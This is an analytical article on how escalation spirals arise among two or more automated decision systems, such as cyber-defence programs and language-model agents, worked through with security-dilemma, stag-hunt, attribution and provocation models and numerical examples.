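# Escalation among three or more automated decision systems

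## Escalation between automated systems: the basic ideas

An automated decision system is software that observes a situation and chooses or recommends actions, using fixed rules, a policy learned from data, or a language model. Companies use such systems to trade shares, set prices and defend networks, and armed forces have begun to use them in planning. When the output of each of two systems becomes part of the other's input, the pair can escalate, meaning that each system's response is more hostile or more costly than the action it responds to, even if nobody intended it.

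For example, two firms might exchange network traffic, each using a program to guard against intrusion. A misconfigured backup tool at firm B tries to open several thousand connections to firm A's servers. A's program detects the burst (it observes), scores it as the likely first stage of a break-in (it infers intent), then blocks ten of B's addresses and probes B's network to find the source (it acts). B's program has no record of the backup tool's error. Its logs show a sudden block followed by outside probes, which could also be the start of an attack, so it blocks twenty of A's addresses and probes A's network more aggressively. A's program then gives B a higher threat score and blocks forty of its addresses.

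The second step is the weak point because A's program can measure traffic but has to estimate its purpose. Its first estimate was a misreading, an error in which one system takes another's harmless act for a hostile one. American planners in the Cold War had a similar problem and, according to *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009), estimated an adversary's intent from its capabilities and worst-case scenarios of how it could use them. A defence program that treats every unexplained scan as hostile applies much the same rule, but faster. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) includes this problem in simulated nuclear crises between pairs of language models. The simulation occasionally replaces a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model is told it was an accident.

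### The kinds of system

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of advanced AI agents as still fairly rare, but already used for tasks ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. Simpler programs are far more common. Trading programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and such programs were active in the "flash crash" of US share prices in May 2010. Pricing programs, such as those that German petrol stations adopted from 2017, adjust a seller's prices using past prices, competitors' prices and the weather. Cyber-defence software filters and blocks traffic. Military decision-support software usually only recommends an action, which an officer then accepts or rejects. Trading programs act without such approval, because competition favours acting faster than their overseers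 can follow.

How a system chooses its next action matters more for escalation than the industry it operates in. The simplest systems follow fixed rules. "Charge one cent less than the cheapest rival" is a complete pricing strategy, and two sellers who both adopt it will go from €1.80 to €1.60 in twenty moves. Neither program estimates the other's objective. The designer made any inference beforehand, by deciding that a rival's lower price always calls for a cut.

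A learned policy comes from training on data or through trial and error, so its designers may not be able to state the rule it follows. Some learned policies stay fixed once in use, while others keep adapting. Hammond and colleagues treat this as a basic distinction. Among non-adaptive agents, only the actions and the surrounding situation change over time, whereas adaptive agents also change their strategies in response to one another.

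Language-model agents can go through the inference step in words. In Payne's simulation, a model must first assess the situation and its rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next move and give a confidence level. It then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides choose at the same time, so each acts on a forecast of the other's move. Researchers can inspect this explicit reasoning, but the models can still misread each other. The reasoning might make some pairs more predictable to each other, since Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another.

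### The security dilemma and two games

A misreading started the escalation between firms A and B, but two systems can also escalate without any error. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how this happens. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Not every protective step has this effect. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening anyone. But Britain needed a navy between the world wars to keep shipping lanes open, and a fleet able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Patching one's own servers is like putting up the bars, because it protects them without threatening a rival. Placing probes inside a rival's network is more like building the fleet, because probes placed for defense could also be used to attack.

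In every table here, each system has two actions, restrain and attack. "Attack" covers any step that harms the other side, even if the system's owner regards it as protection. The first number in each cell is for A and the second is for B. This table shows how safe each system is, on an arbitrary scale.

| Security dilemma (safety) | B restrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
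| **A attacks** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A alone takes the step, its safety rises from 5 to 7 and B's falls to 0. B can then raise its safety to 4 by taking the same step, which lowers A's to 4 as well. Both then end up less safe than they began, even though each acted to become safer.

Whether the systems will escalate in this way depends on how much the step lowers their scores. Suppose it takes 1 point off the score of any system that takes it. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each system scores higher by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would score higher if they all held back than if they all attacked.

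| Prisoner's dilemma (payoffs) | B restrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A attacks** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 6 by attacking and 5 by restraining. If B attacks, A gets 3 by attacking and 0 by restraining. The same holds for B, so both attack and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had restrained.

Now suppose the step lowers a system's payoff by 3. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which every system does best if they all hold back, but a system that holds back does badly if any other attacks.

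| Stag hunt (payoffs) | B restrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together but will lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. No hunter prefers the rabbit, but as Jervis points out, a hunter may still leave because he doubts the others. One of them might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a rabbit, or might distrust someone else in the group. Voicing this suspicion makes things worse because it gives the others more reason to expect someone to leave. In software, the equivalent of this doubt is an estimated probability that the other side will attack. If that probability is high enough, attacking scores better than restraint.

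The two games differ in their Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma above has only one, in which both systems attack. Leaving aside strategies that choose at random, the stag hunt has two, one in which both systems restrain themselves and one in which both attack. When both attack, each gets 1. Each would get 5 if both switched to restraint, but a system that switched alone would get 0. Two systems can therefore remain at the worse equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which one they will reach.

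All this assumes the game is played once. Jervis notes that when players repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, attacking is no longer the only rational choice, and the situation can be analysed in much the same terms as a stag hunt. He also identifies the payoff to a side that restrains itself while the other attacks as the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait for clearer evidence rather than strike at the first ambiguous sign. The literature does not always use these labels consistently. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, for instance, Chupilkin (2026) has language-model agents choose between "attack" and "do nothing" under the payoff ranking of a prisoner's dilemma, but calls the game a repeated security dilemma.

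### Two models, opposite advice

Suppose a human operator at firm A has to decide how to respond to B's block of twenty addresses. She could lift A's own blocks and explain, or she could block more addresses and warn of worse. Jervis set out two accounts of escalation, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, define. In the spiral model, conflict grows out of punishment. One side punishes the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively, and the first concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, conflict grows out of concessions. One side gives way, believing this will satisfy the other. The other takes the concession for weakness, demands more, and may not believe a later warning even when it is serious. The spiral model implies that the operator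 should conciliate, and the deterrence model that she should stand firm.

The tables show how both pieces of advice can be right. Suppose a warning from A raises B's estimate that A will attack. In the stag hunt, B's best reply to an expected attack is to attack (1 against 0), so the warning backfires. If a mutual attack in the prisoner's dilemma is ruinous, worth −1 to each side instead of 3, the game becomes Chicken, which Jervis connects with the logic of deterrence. B's best reply to an expected attack is then to restrain (0 against −1), so the warning works. Reassurance has the opposite effect in each game, leading B to restrain in the stag hunt (5 against 4) and to attack in Chicken (6 against 5). The operator needs to know B's payoffs, but she can't learn them from a log of blocked addresses.

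People are bad at this judgement in both directions. Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy, in which leaders don't see that their own arms alarm others or that others may arm out of fear. Leaders who assume the other side knows their weapons are defensive see its objections as proof of aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson made nearly this argument in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, when he said that only a nation contemplating attack had anything to fear from it. The opposite error did at least as much harm. British leaders who believed that an unnecessary spiral had helped cause the First World War were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

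Better information would prevent only some spirals. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Van Evera distinguishes spirals caused by a false belief, either that threats generally produce compliance or that the other side has no interests at stake, from those caused by the security dilemma. In the second kind, each side knows that its actions threaten the other and will provoke a response, but sees no other way to be safe. Perfect sensors would have prevented the first exchange between firms A and B, but they would not help two systems in the prisoner's dilemma above, where each does better by attacking even when it knows exactly what the other will do.

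In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) coded the sequence of actions in 475 international crises and estimated whether each kind of action tended to shorten or prolong a crisis. They found support for neither model in its classic form, and argue that both average over conditions that determine the direction of a given move's effect. Duration is an imperfect measure of hostility, since a short crisis isn't always a mild one. In Payne's 21 simulated crises, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, which is closer to the spiral model, though this evidence comes from only three language models in one simulation. A program with a fixed rule for retaliation has one of the two models built in and will apply it to every rival, whereas a human operator can change her mind as evidence comes in.

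### Adding a third system

Now connect a firm C, with its own defence program, to the networks of A and B.

- There are more pairs in which trouble can start: one pair among two systems, three among three, six among four.
- When A detects an intrusion from outside, the source may be B or C, and A's program has to work out which.
- C's program observes what A does to B, and may change its own settings because of an act that nobody aimed at C.
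- If A blocks a range of addresses that B and C share, its retaliation against B also hits C.
- Any two of the three can act together against the remaining one, a danger that Jervis takes seriously enough to call the security dilemma insoluble when each state expects many others to join in any attack.

Larger groups are not clearly more dangerous than smaller ones. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether a bipolar world, with two major powers, is more stable than a multipolar one, with three or more. The question is hard to settle partly because, as Chupilkin observes, the number of actors in real conflicts varies together with their time horizons, channels of communication, beliefs and past dealings. Markets and computer networks have the same problem. A market with twenty trading programs also differs from one with two in its speed and anonymity, so a crash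 in the larger market could be due more to those differences than to the eighteen additional programs.

The question is whether the number of systems itself changes the outcome, or whether other things that change along with it do. Answering it requires comparing the larger group with a two-player baseline, which is the same model or experiment with exactly two systems. Chupilkin's experiment makes this comparison by replacing two agents with three while keeping the rules on timing, information and communication the same. The payoffs still had to change a little. An agent's worst outcome had been to do nothing while its one opponent attacked, and with three agents it became to do nothing while at least one of the other two attacked.

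## Working out who did what, and why

Adding a third system to a pair increases the number of readings that can go wrong, even if no system gets worse at reading the others. Suppose every system watches every other, as the programs of firms A, B and C do. Each of n systems reads n − 1 others, so the group makes n(n − 1) readings per round. If each reading independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one misreading in a round is 1 − 0.99^(n(n − 1)).

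| Systems | Readings per round | Chance of at least one misreading | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0% | 50 rounds |
| 3 | 6 | 5.9% | 17 rounds |
| 8 | 56 | 43% | 2.3 rounds |

To have the same chance of a misreading as the pair, the group of eight would need an error rate of about one in 2,800 readings instead of one in 100. The count is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that every system watches all the others, and in many networks they don't. If each of the eight watched only two others, there would be 16 readings and a 15% chance of at least one misreading.

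Independent errors are a doubtful assumption for software, because firms often buy the same product or build on the same language model. Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks of networks of agents. Suppose A and B each misread a harmless act by C 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them misreads it 1.98% of the time, and both do 0.01% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, exactly one misreads it 0.99% of the time, and both do about 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often as before. If A and B always err together, they never disagree, and 1% of C's harmless acts turn both of them against it.

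In a group of eight identical systems, the 43% falls to 7.7% because there are only eight separate chances of error per round. This assumes that errors about different systems' acts stay independent. But each error sets the other seven systems against the same innocent one. This can't happen in a pair, where only one other system interprets each act.

The rarer, larger error is probably harder to catch. If A alone misreads C, it can compare its assessment with B's and find that they differ. If B runs the same model on the same data, it repeats A's mistake, and its agreement looks like confirmation. A shared model also gives an attacker a single target, because an input that fools one copy should fool the others too. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that deliberately crafted false data could make deep neural networks misidentify what they saw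 with high confidence, and that the networks then in wide use had this weakness.

### What A thinks B thinks C intends

Suppose system B starts blocking system A's addresses. B may be preparing an attack, or it may predict that system C is about to attack with A's help. A's best response therefore depends on its estimate of what B predicts C will do.

Chains like this start from one system and can pass at each step to any system except the current one. With n systems, there are n − 1 choices at each step, so each system starts (n − 1)^L chains of depth L. With two systems, A starts only one chain at any depth, in which it estimates B's estimate of A, and so on. With three, A starts four chains of depth two (A-B-A, A-B-C, A-C-A and A-C-B) and eight of depth three. With eight, it starts 343 chains of depth three.

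Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned this into a method of planning. They began with the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes one agent acting in a world it can't observe directly. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the observations the agent may receive in each state, and the rewards. The agent assigns a probability to every state. It updates these probabilities, called its belief, by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Any other agents appear only as random noise in how the world changes.

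The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, adds models of the other agents to the state, so an agent's beliefs cover both the world and what the other agents may be like, including what they believe. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, a level-2 agent has beliefs about their level-1 models, and so on. An agent cannot observe or directly alter another's model and can only infer it from what happens.

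Their example is a game with a tiger behind one door and a prize behind another. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one turn left, opening a door beats listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes the player 85% sure, and two growls from the same side make the player 97% sure, which is enough. If there is a second player, however, the tiger is moved to a random side whenever that player opens a door. If that happened between the two growls, the first growl is worthless and the probability is back to 85%. A creak is an imperfect clue that the other player opened a door, and interpreting it means estimating when that player would have felt sure enough to open one. In a network of firms, A's evidence about C can become outdated in the same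 way if B has since acted on C.

Nested modelling requires a lot of computation. An agent that considers M models of one other agent at each level has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs to reach depth l, and ordinary POMDPs are already hard. Adding agents makes the problem larger at every level, because the state must include a model of each one. With ten candidate models per agent, there are 10 possibilities for one rival, 100 combinations for two, and 10 million for seven. Unlimited nesting cannot be computed at all, because a perfect modeller would have to model others' models of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop (the halting problem).

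A system can stop at a shallow level, but it may then fail to predict a rival that reasons more deeply. A cruder method, fictitious play, assumes each rival chooses its actions from a fixed distribution and estimates that distribution from past frequencies. Suppose B has attacked A in 2 of the last 100 rounds, both times just after C attacked B. A then estimates the chance that B will attack at about 2% in every round, including the round after C next attacks B, when an attack may be close to certain.

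Sampling is less crude. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) samples a manageable number of possible beliefs at each level and updates only those. This makes beliefs easier to track but doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

Language models offer another shortcut, because they can guess a rival's aims directly from a description of its behaviour. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) lists this approach alongside Bayesian methods and neural networks that learn to model other agents' mental states from a few observations. Newer models may not be better at it. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) introduces a game that tests whether a model can reason about what other players believe and intend, and that is otherwise as easy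 as possible. Reasoning models that were then state of the art did significantly worse than their older counterparts on some of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced them, so the ranking may have changed. If a model's error rate rises with the number of rivals it has to track, the 43% in the first table is too low.

### An outage with two suspects

A system may have to work out which rival acted before asking why. Suppose firm A's payment servers go down for an hour, and the logs show a burst of traffic from B's addresses. B may have attacked, C may have attacked through machines it rents on B's network, or there may have been no attack and a faulty tool at B sent the traffic. The table uses Bayes' rule to update the estimates A held before it saw the addresses.

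| Possible cause | Probability before | Chance of traffic from B's addresses | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B attacked | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 70.6% |
| C attacked | 10% | 40% | 0.04 | 11.8% |
| A fault | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 17.6% |

Suppose that A gains 0.3 by hitting the culprit and loses 0.7 by hitting an innocent firm. Retaliating against B is then worthwhile if the probability that B is guilty is above 70%. Here it is 71%, so A's program retaliates. In 29% of such cases, it will hit B when B did nothing. C was responsible in some of those cases and goes unpunished, and B can find no reason for the attack in its own logs.

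In the two-player baseline, which removes C but keeps the odds between B and a fault the same, the probability that B is guilty is 80%. With no third player, A can wrongly punish B only by mistaking a fault for an attack.

If C is put back and becomes twice as active, so that it causes 20% of outages and faults cause 50%, the same traffic gives only a 65% probability that B is guilty, and A's program holds back. B could then attack A in this way without being punished, even though nothing about B has changed.

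### Hiding behind a more aggressive rival

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a general model of this problem, with one defender and n potential attackers.

1. Chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity. Attacker i knows privately what an attack is worth to it, xᵢ, and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender receives a signal. It may indicate business as usual, or it may point more or less clearly to one of the attackers.
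3. The defender estimates how likely each attacker is to be guilty. It gains yᵢ by retaliating against attacker i if i is guilty, and yᵢ − 1 if i is innocent, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − yᵢ.
4. Any attacker that suffers retaliation loses 1, whether or not it was guilty.

If qⱼ is the chance that attacker j attacks in a given round, πⱼ(s) the chance that its attack produces signal s, and π₀(s) the chance of the same signal when nobody attacks, then

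P(i is guilty, given s) = qᵢπᵢ(s) / [Σⱼ qⱼπⱼ(s) + (1 − Σⱼ qⱼ)π₀(s)].

The outage table is this formula with numbers in it, and A's 70% threshold corresponds to a yᵢ of 0.3.

An attacker weighs what it would gain against how much an attack would raise its risk of retaliation. B's attack raises the chance of the incriminating traffic from 10% to 80%. If A retaliates whenever it sees that traffic, B will attack only when the gain exceeds 0.7 times the harm it would suffer from retaliation. If C's greater activity has stopped A from retaliating, B will attack for any gain, leaving aside other evidence that might expose it. One attacker's aggression therefore makes the others more willing to attack, even though each considers only its own gains and losses and they haven't coordinated.

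The model has only one equilibrium, so this does not become a runaway process. As B attacks more often, it becomes more suspect again, and the defender resumes retaliating against it at least some of the time. Suspicion depends on how active the attackers are relative to one another. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would remain at least as suspect as before, because false alarms would make up a smaller share of the signals. Baliga and colleagues contrast this with models of crime waves, in which more crime stretches police resources and a city can settle at either a low or a high level of crime.

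Attackers seem to use this cover. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. The United States has also come close to striking the wrong party. In 1998, it was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when it found intrusions into Defense Department networks. It traced them to Abu Dhabi, attributed them to Iraq and sent a strike team, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

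### When better detection makes things worse

Baliga and colleagues show that only some improvements in what a defender can see strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers. Missing an attack can also be better for deterrence than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party, because such mistakes make the same evidence less convincing when it points to the real attacker.

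In their example of an improvement that backfires, Iran defends against Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the other two thirds produce signal 1. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, produce signal 1 or produce signal 2. Given the chance, Israel attacks four times in five and Saudi Arabia half the time. After signal 1, the probability that Israel attacked is therefore 16/21, or 76%. Signal 2 can only come from a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates after either signal, because both probabilities are above its threshold of 75%.

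Then Iran's sensors improve, and it detects every Israeli attack. But the attacks it used to miss now produce signal 2, which had previously been a clear sign of a Saudi attack.

- After signal 2, the probability that Saudi Arabia is guilty falls from 100% to 38%, and Iran stops retaliating.
- Saudi Arabia no longer has anything to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
- Signal 1 is now more likely than before to come from a Saudi attack, so the probability that it points to Israel falls from 76% to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after signal 1 too.
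- Israel attacks at every opportunity as well.

Each country has a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack, so the chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67% even though Iran now misses fewer attacks. The collapse requires two attackers because each one's attacks must confuse the evidence against the other.

A different kind of improvement, more precise evidence, can backfire even with only one attacker, so it can be a problem for pairs as well as larger groups. Suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that appears only in North Korean attacks, and they can find it in a quarter of those attacks. An alarm without the snippet is now more likely to seem false, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate after it. In the paper's example, the probability of an attack rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

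A defender can do better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance. The best policy responds more firmly to only some signals, and may respond less to ambiguous ones. It concentrates on attackers whose behaviour the threat will change, who may not be the most aggressive.

Software is good at keeping such commitments, since a program carries out its rule whether or not anyone would still choose to at the time. How much else carries over depends on how the program assigns blame. Suppose A's rule is to strike back at whichever network the traffic came from. A's treatment of B then doesn't depend on how active C has been, so C's aggression can't make B more likely to attack. But anyone who can send traffic through B's network can make A strike B. If A's program instead scores suspects by their past behaviour, as the Bayesian defender does, it is harder to fool this way, but less active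 attackers can escape blame because suspicion falls on more active ones.

The model also assumes that attackers know what the defender can detect. The paper suggests that the same effects would appear if attackers knew this only roughly, and adaptive programs might learn it by trial and error. A more serious limit for the study of escalation is that the game ends when the defender retaliates. A firm that suffers retaliation for another's attack cannot hit back, so the model measures how often attacks occur but not the exchange that might follow.

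### A third party that wants a fight

So far, C has attacked for its own benefit, and trouble between A and B has been a side effect. But a third party may also want that trouble. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, asked how much harm such a party could do with words alone. One of their motivating cases is the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistani intelligence. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had gone after the September 11 attacks.

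In the model, A and B choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A player that holds back while the other attacks loses d. A player that attacks gains μ if the other holds back, and loses c either way. The value of c differs between players, and each knows only its own. Suppose μ is 2, d is 6, and c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A player whose c is below 2 attacks regardless of what it expects the other to do, and a player whose c is above 6 never attacks. A player whose c is between 2 and 6 is in a stag hunt and attacks only if it thinks the other is likely enough to attack. Without outside interference, each player attacks one time in three, and both hold back 44% of the time.

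Now add a provocateur, E, that wants A to attack and B to show restraint. E knows A's cost, and both players know exactly what E wants. E can only send a public message. It gains nothing from provocation if A will attack anyway or can't be provoked into attacking, because the message would only make B more aggressive. So E sends it only when A would otherwise show restraint but would attack out of fear of B. With the numbers above, this requires A's cost to be between about 3.4 and 4.4, which happens 10% of the time.

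B can work this out, so when it hears the provocation it concludes that A will attack, and B attacks too unless its own cost is above 6. A expects this and attacks, as B concluded. If E stays silent, B learns that A isn't one of the hesitant types that E could have provoked. Those types would have held back if E hadn't existed, so without them A looks slightly more dangerous, and B attacks 35% of the time instead of 33%. E's presence lowers the chance that both hold back from 44% to 36% and raises the chance that both attack from 11% to 18%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that E makes A and B worse off whatever their costs, even if they are aggressive enough to share E's preferences.

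With these numbers, adding a second provocateur on B's side lowers the chance of joint restraint to 33%. It wouldn't always do so, because A can take this provocateur's silence as a sign that B is less likely to attack. If the gain from attacking a restrained opponent (μ) is larger than the loss from being caught unprepared (d), fear makes hesitant players back down, as in Chicken, and a provocateur's message has no effect. A pacifist, however, can then influence the outcome by holding a peace rally in A's country, which encourages B to be more aggressive and leads A to give way.

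A provocateur can also act in disguise. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party sets off, and catalytic escalation is the same idea at any level of conflict. The third party intends the escalation, but neither of the parties that end up fighting does. This distinguishes it from accidental escalation, which Horowitz and colleagues define as an escalatory act that a state commits unintentionally, for instance through a malfunction. It also differs from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing a rival's red line.

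The outage shows how a disguised attack might work. Suppose C learns to imitate B well enough that 80% of its attacks come from B's addresses instead of 40%. If A's program doesn't account for this change, it still calculates a 70.6% probability that B is guilty whenever it detects such traffic, and four in five of C's attacks will lead A to retaliate against B. If the program does account for it, the probability drops to 63%, and A never retaliates on this evidence. C can then no longer provoke retaliation against B this way, but B also escapes retaliation when it really is the attacker. Baliga and colleagues find that the most attractive rivals to imitate are those that are aggressive and easy to identify, because evidence against them is the most convincing. Their imitator wants to avoid punishment, though, whereas a catalytic attacker wants someone else to be punished.

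Provoking software might be easier than provoking a government. E has to know how A will react, and if A uses a commercial product, E can buy a copy and test it to find out what triggers retaliation. If A and B both subscribe to the same feed of threat reports, a false report there would serve as the public message. A program that retaliates above a fixed threat score would respond to the report regardless of who sent it. Silence is less likely to have the same effect on software as on a government, because B's program would have to detect that no provocation had come and infer something about A from that.

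A language model could consider who sent the message and what they wanted. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, both players understand the provocateur's motives perfectly, and the message still works because each expects the other to react to it. To ignore the provocation safely, A would need good reason to believe that B will ignore it too. A promise from B wouldn't be enough, since B gains from A's restraint even if B plans to attack.

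## Fear of being attacked first

A system that knows its rival is peaceful may still have a reason to attack if it suspects that the rival is afraid of it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this suspicion alone could drive two rational players into a war that neither wanted. His chapter on the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But if the burglar thinks that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, he has a reason to shoot first.

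Firm A's program may rate an attack by firm B as more likely solely because it calculates that B's program now rates an attack by A as more likely. This can happen even when neither program has misread anything and no provocateur has sent a message.

### A stag hunt for any number of players

The following stag hunt works for a group of any size. It is simpler than the earlier one because attacking always pays the same.

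| A system's own action | All others restrain | At least one other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The expected payoff from restraint is 4 times the probability that all the others restrain, so restraint beats attacking when that probability is above 0.4. This threshold is the same for every group size, but it is harder to meet in larger groups. If rivals decide independently and each restrains with probability q, all n − 1 of them restrain with probability q^(n − 1). Restraint is then worthwhile only if q is above 0.40 in a pair, 0.63 in a group of three and 0.88 in a group of eight.

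If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, a system with eight rivals has a 43% chance that none attacks, so it should hold back. With a ninth rival, the chance falls to 39%, and the system should attack.

It matters a great deal whether the rivals choose independently. If they all run the same program and always make the same choice, a 40% chance that the program shows restraint is enough in a group of any size. Shared software can turn several systems against one innocent rival when it misclassifies an act, but in this game it makes a large group as easy to trust as a single rival.

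Schelling wanted to know whether small suspicions would reinforce each other. He gave each player a known probability of attacking even when it should hold back, whether through irrationality, an accident or a payoff that others had misjudged. In his example, each player gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5. If the other player means to hold back but has a 20% chance of attacking anyway, holding back yields 0.7 on average and attacking yields 0.4. Both players therefore choose to hold back, and the risk stays at 20%. If the risk for either player rises above 50%, both attack for certain.

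A risk that everyone knows about therefore leaves the players' decisions unchanged up to a limit, beyond which they all attack. In the stag hunt above, the limit is a 60% risk per rival in a pair, 37% in a group of three and 12% in a group of eight. If every system has a 10% risk of attacking by accident, a group of nine will choose restraint, but adding a tenth system makes them all attack.

The same reasoning led Schelling to conclude that a player may gain by reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. Suppose that one player in his example is 60% likely to attack by mistake. The reliable player gets 0.2 on average by attacking and 0.1 by restraining, so it attacks, and the unreliable player can predict this and attacks too. But if the reliable player could not achieve surprise, its attack would be worth nothing, so it would restrain and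 both players would do better.

### Private doubts about the payoffs

So far, nothing determines which of the stag hunt's two equilibria the players reach. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proposed a way to choose between them. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a wide range, and each player observes them with a small private error. For two players with two actions each, they proved that only one equilibrium remains as the errors shrink towards zero. In a symmetric game, it is the one in which both players choose the action with the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

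To apply this to the stag hunt, suppose the payoff from attacking could be anything from below 0 to above 4, and each of two systems has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it.

1. A system with an estimate above 4 attacks, because restraint never pays more than 4. A system with an estimate below 0 restrains.
2. A system with an estimate just below 4 sees roughly even odds that the other's estimate is above 4 and that the other will therefore attack. Restraint is then worth only about 2, so this system attacks as well.
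3. Each system can work this out about the other, so systems with slightly lower estimates now have the same reason to attack. The argument repeats until the estimate reaches 2.
4. The same argument runs upwards from 0. A system with an estimate just above 0 sees at least roughly even odds that the other will restrain, so restraint is worth about 2 or more and it restrains. This also repeats until the estimate reaches 2.

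Each system therefore attacks if its estimate is above 2 and holds back if it is below 2. When the true payoff from attacking is 1.6 and the errors are small, both hold back.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, extended the argument to n players. A system whose estimate is at the cut-off expects the others to hold back if their estimates are lower and to attack if they are higher. It doesn't know how its error compares with theirs, so its estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the n estimates. The number of others that hold back is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1, and the probability that all of them hold back is 1/n.

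At the cut-off, restraint is therefore worth 4/n, which is 2 for two systems, 1.33 for three and 0.5 for eight. With an attack payoff of 1.6, a group of two restrains but a group of three attacks. The three attack even if all their estimates of the payoff are accurate to within a thousandth of a point and show that joint restraint would give each system more than twice as much. Shrinking the errors further doesn't help, because the 1/n does not depend on their size. Each system still has to allow for what another may believe about a third, and this chain of beliefs eventually reaches a case in which attacking is the only sensible choice.

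A program wouldn't have to follow the whole chain. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that a much simpler procedure gives the same answer. The player estimates the payoff, treats every possible share of cooperating opponents as equally likely, and chooses the action that does best on average.

Other theories of equilibrium selection make different assumptions about the rivals. Harsanyi and Selten's theory starts by assuming that each rival has its own random estimate of the chance that all the others will restrain. In this game, a rival restrains if its estimate is above 40%, which happens 60% of the time if all estimates are equally likely. Güth and Kalkofen's rule treats every rival as a separate coin toss, while another rule of Güth's treats them all as acting together. The table shows the chance that all the others restrain under each assumption.

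| Assumption about the rivals | 2 systems | 3 systems | 8 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number of restrainers is equally likely (global game) | 50% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Each restrains with probability 0.6, independently (Harsanyi and Selten) | 60% | 36% | 3% |
| Each restrains with probability 0.5, independently (Güth and Kalkofen) | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| All restrain or all attack, with even odds (Güth) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

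The first three rules all select restraint for two systems and attack for three. The last selects restraint for any number of systems, and Güth conceded that ignoring the number of players might be a serious flaw. The first three don't always agree. If the payoff from attacking were 1.4, Harsanyi and Selten's rule would select restraint for three systems, but the global game would still select attack.

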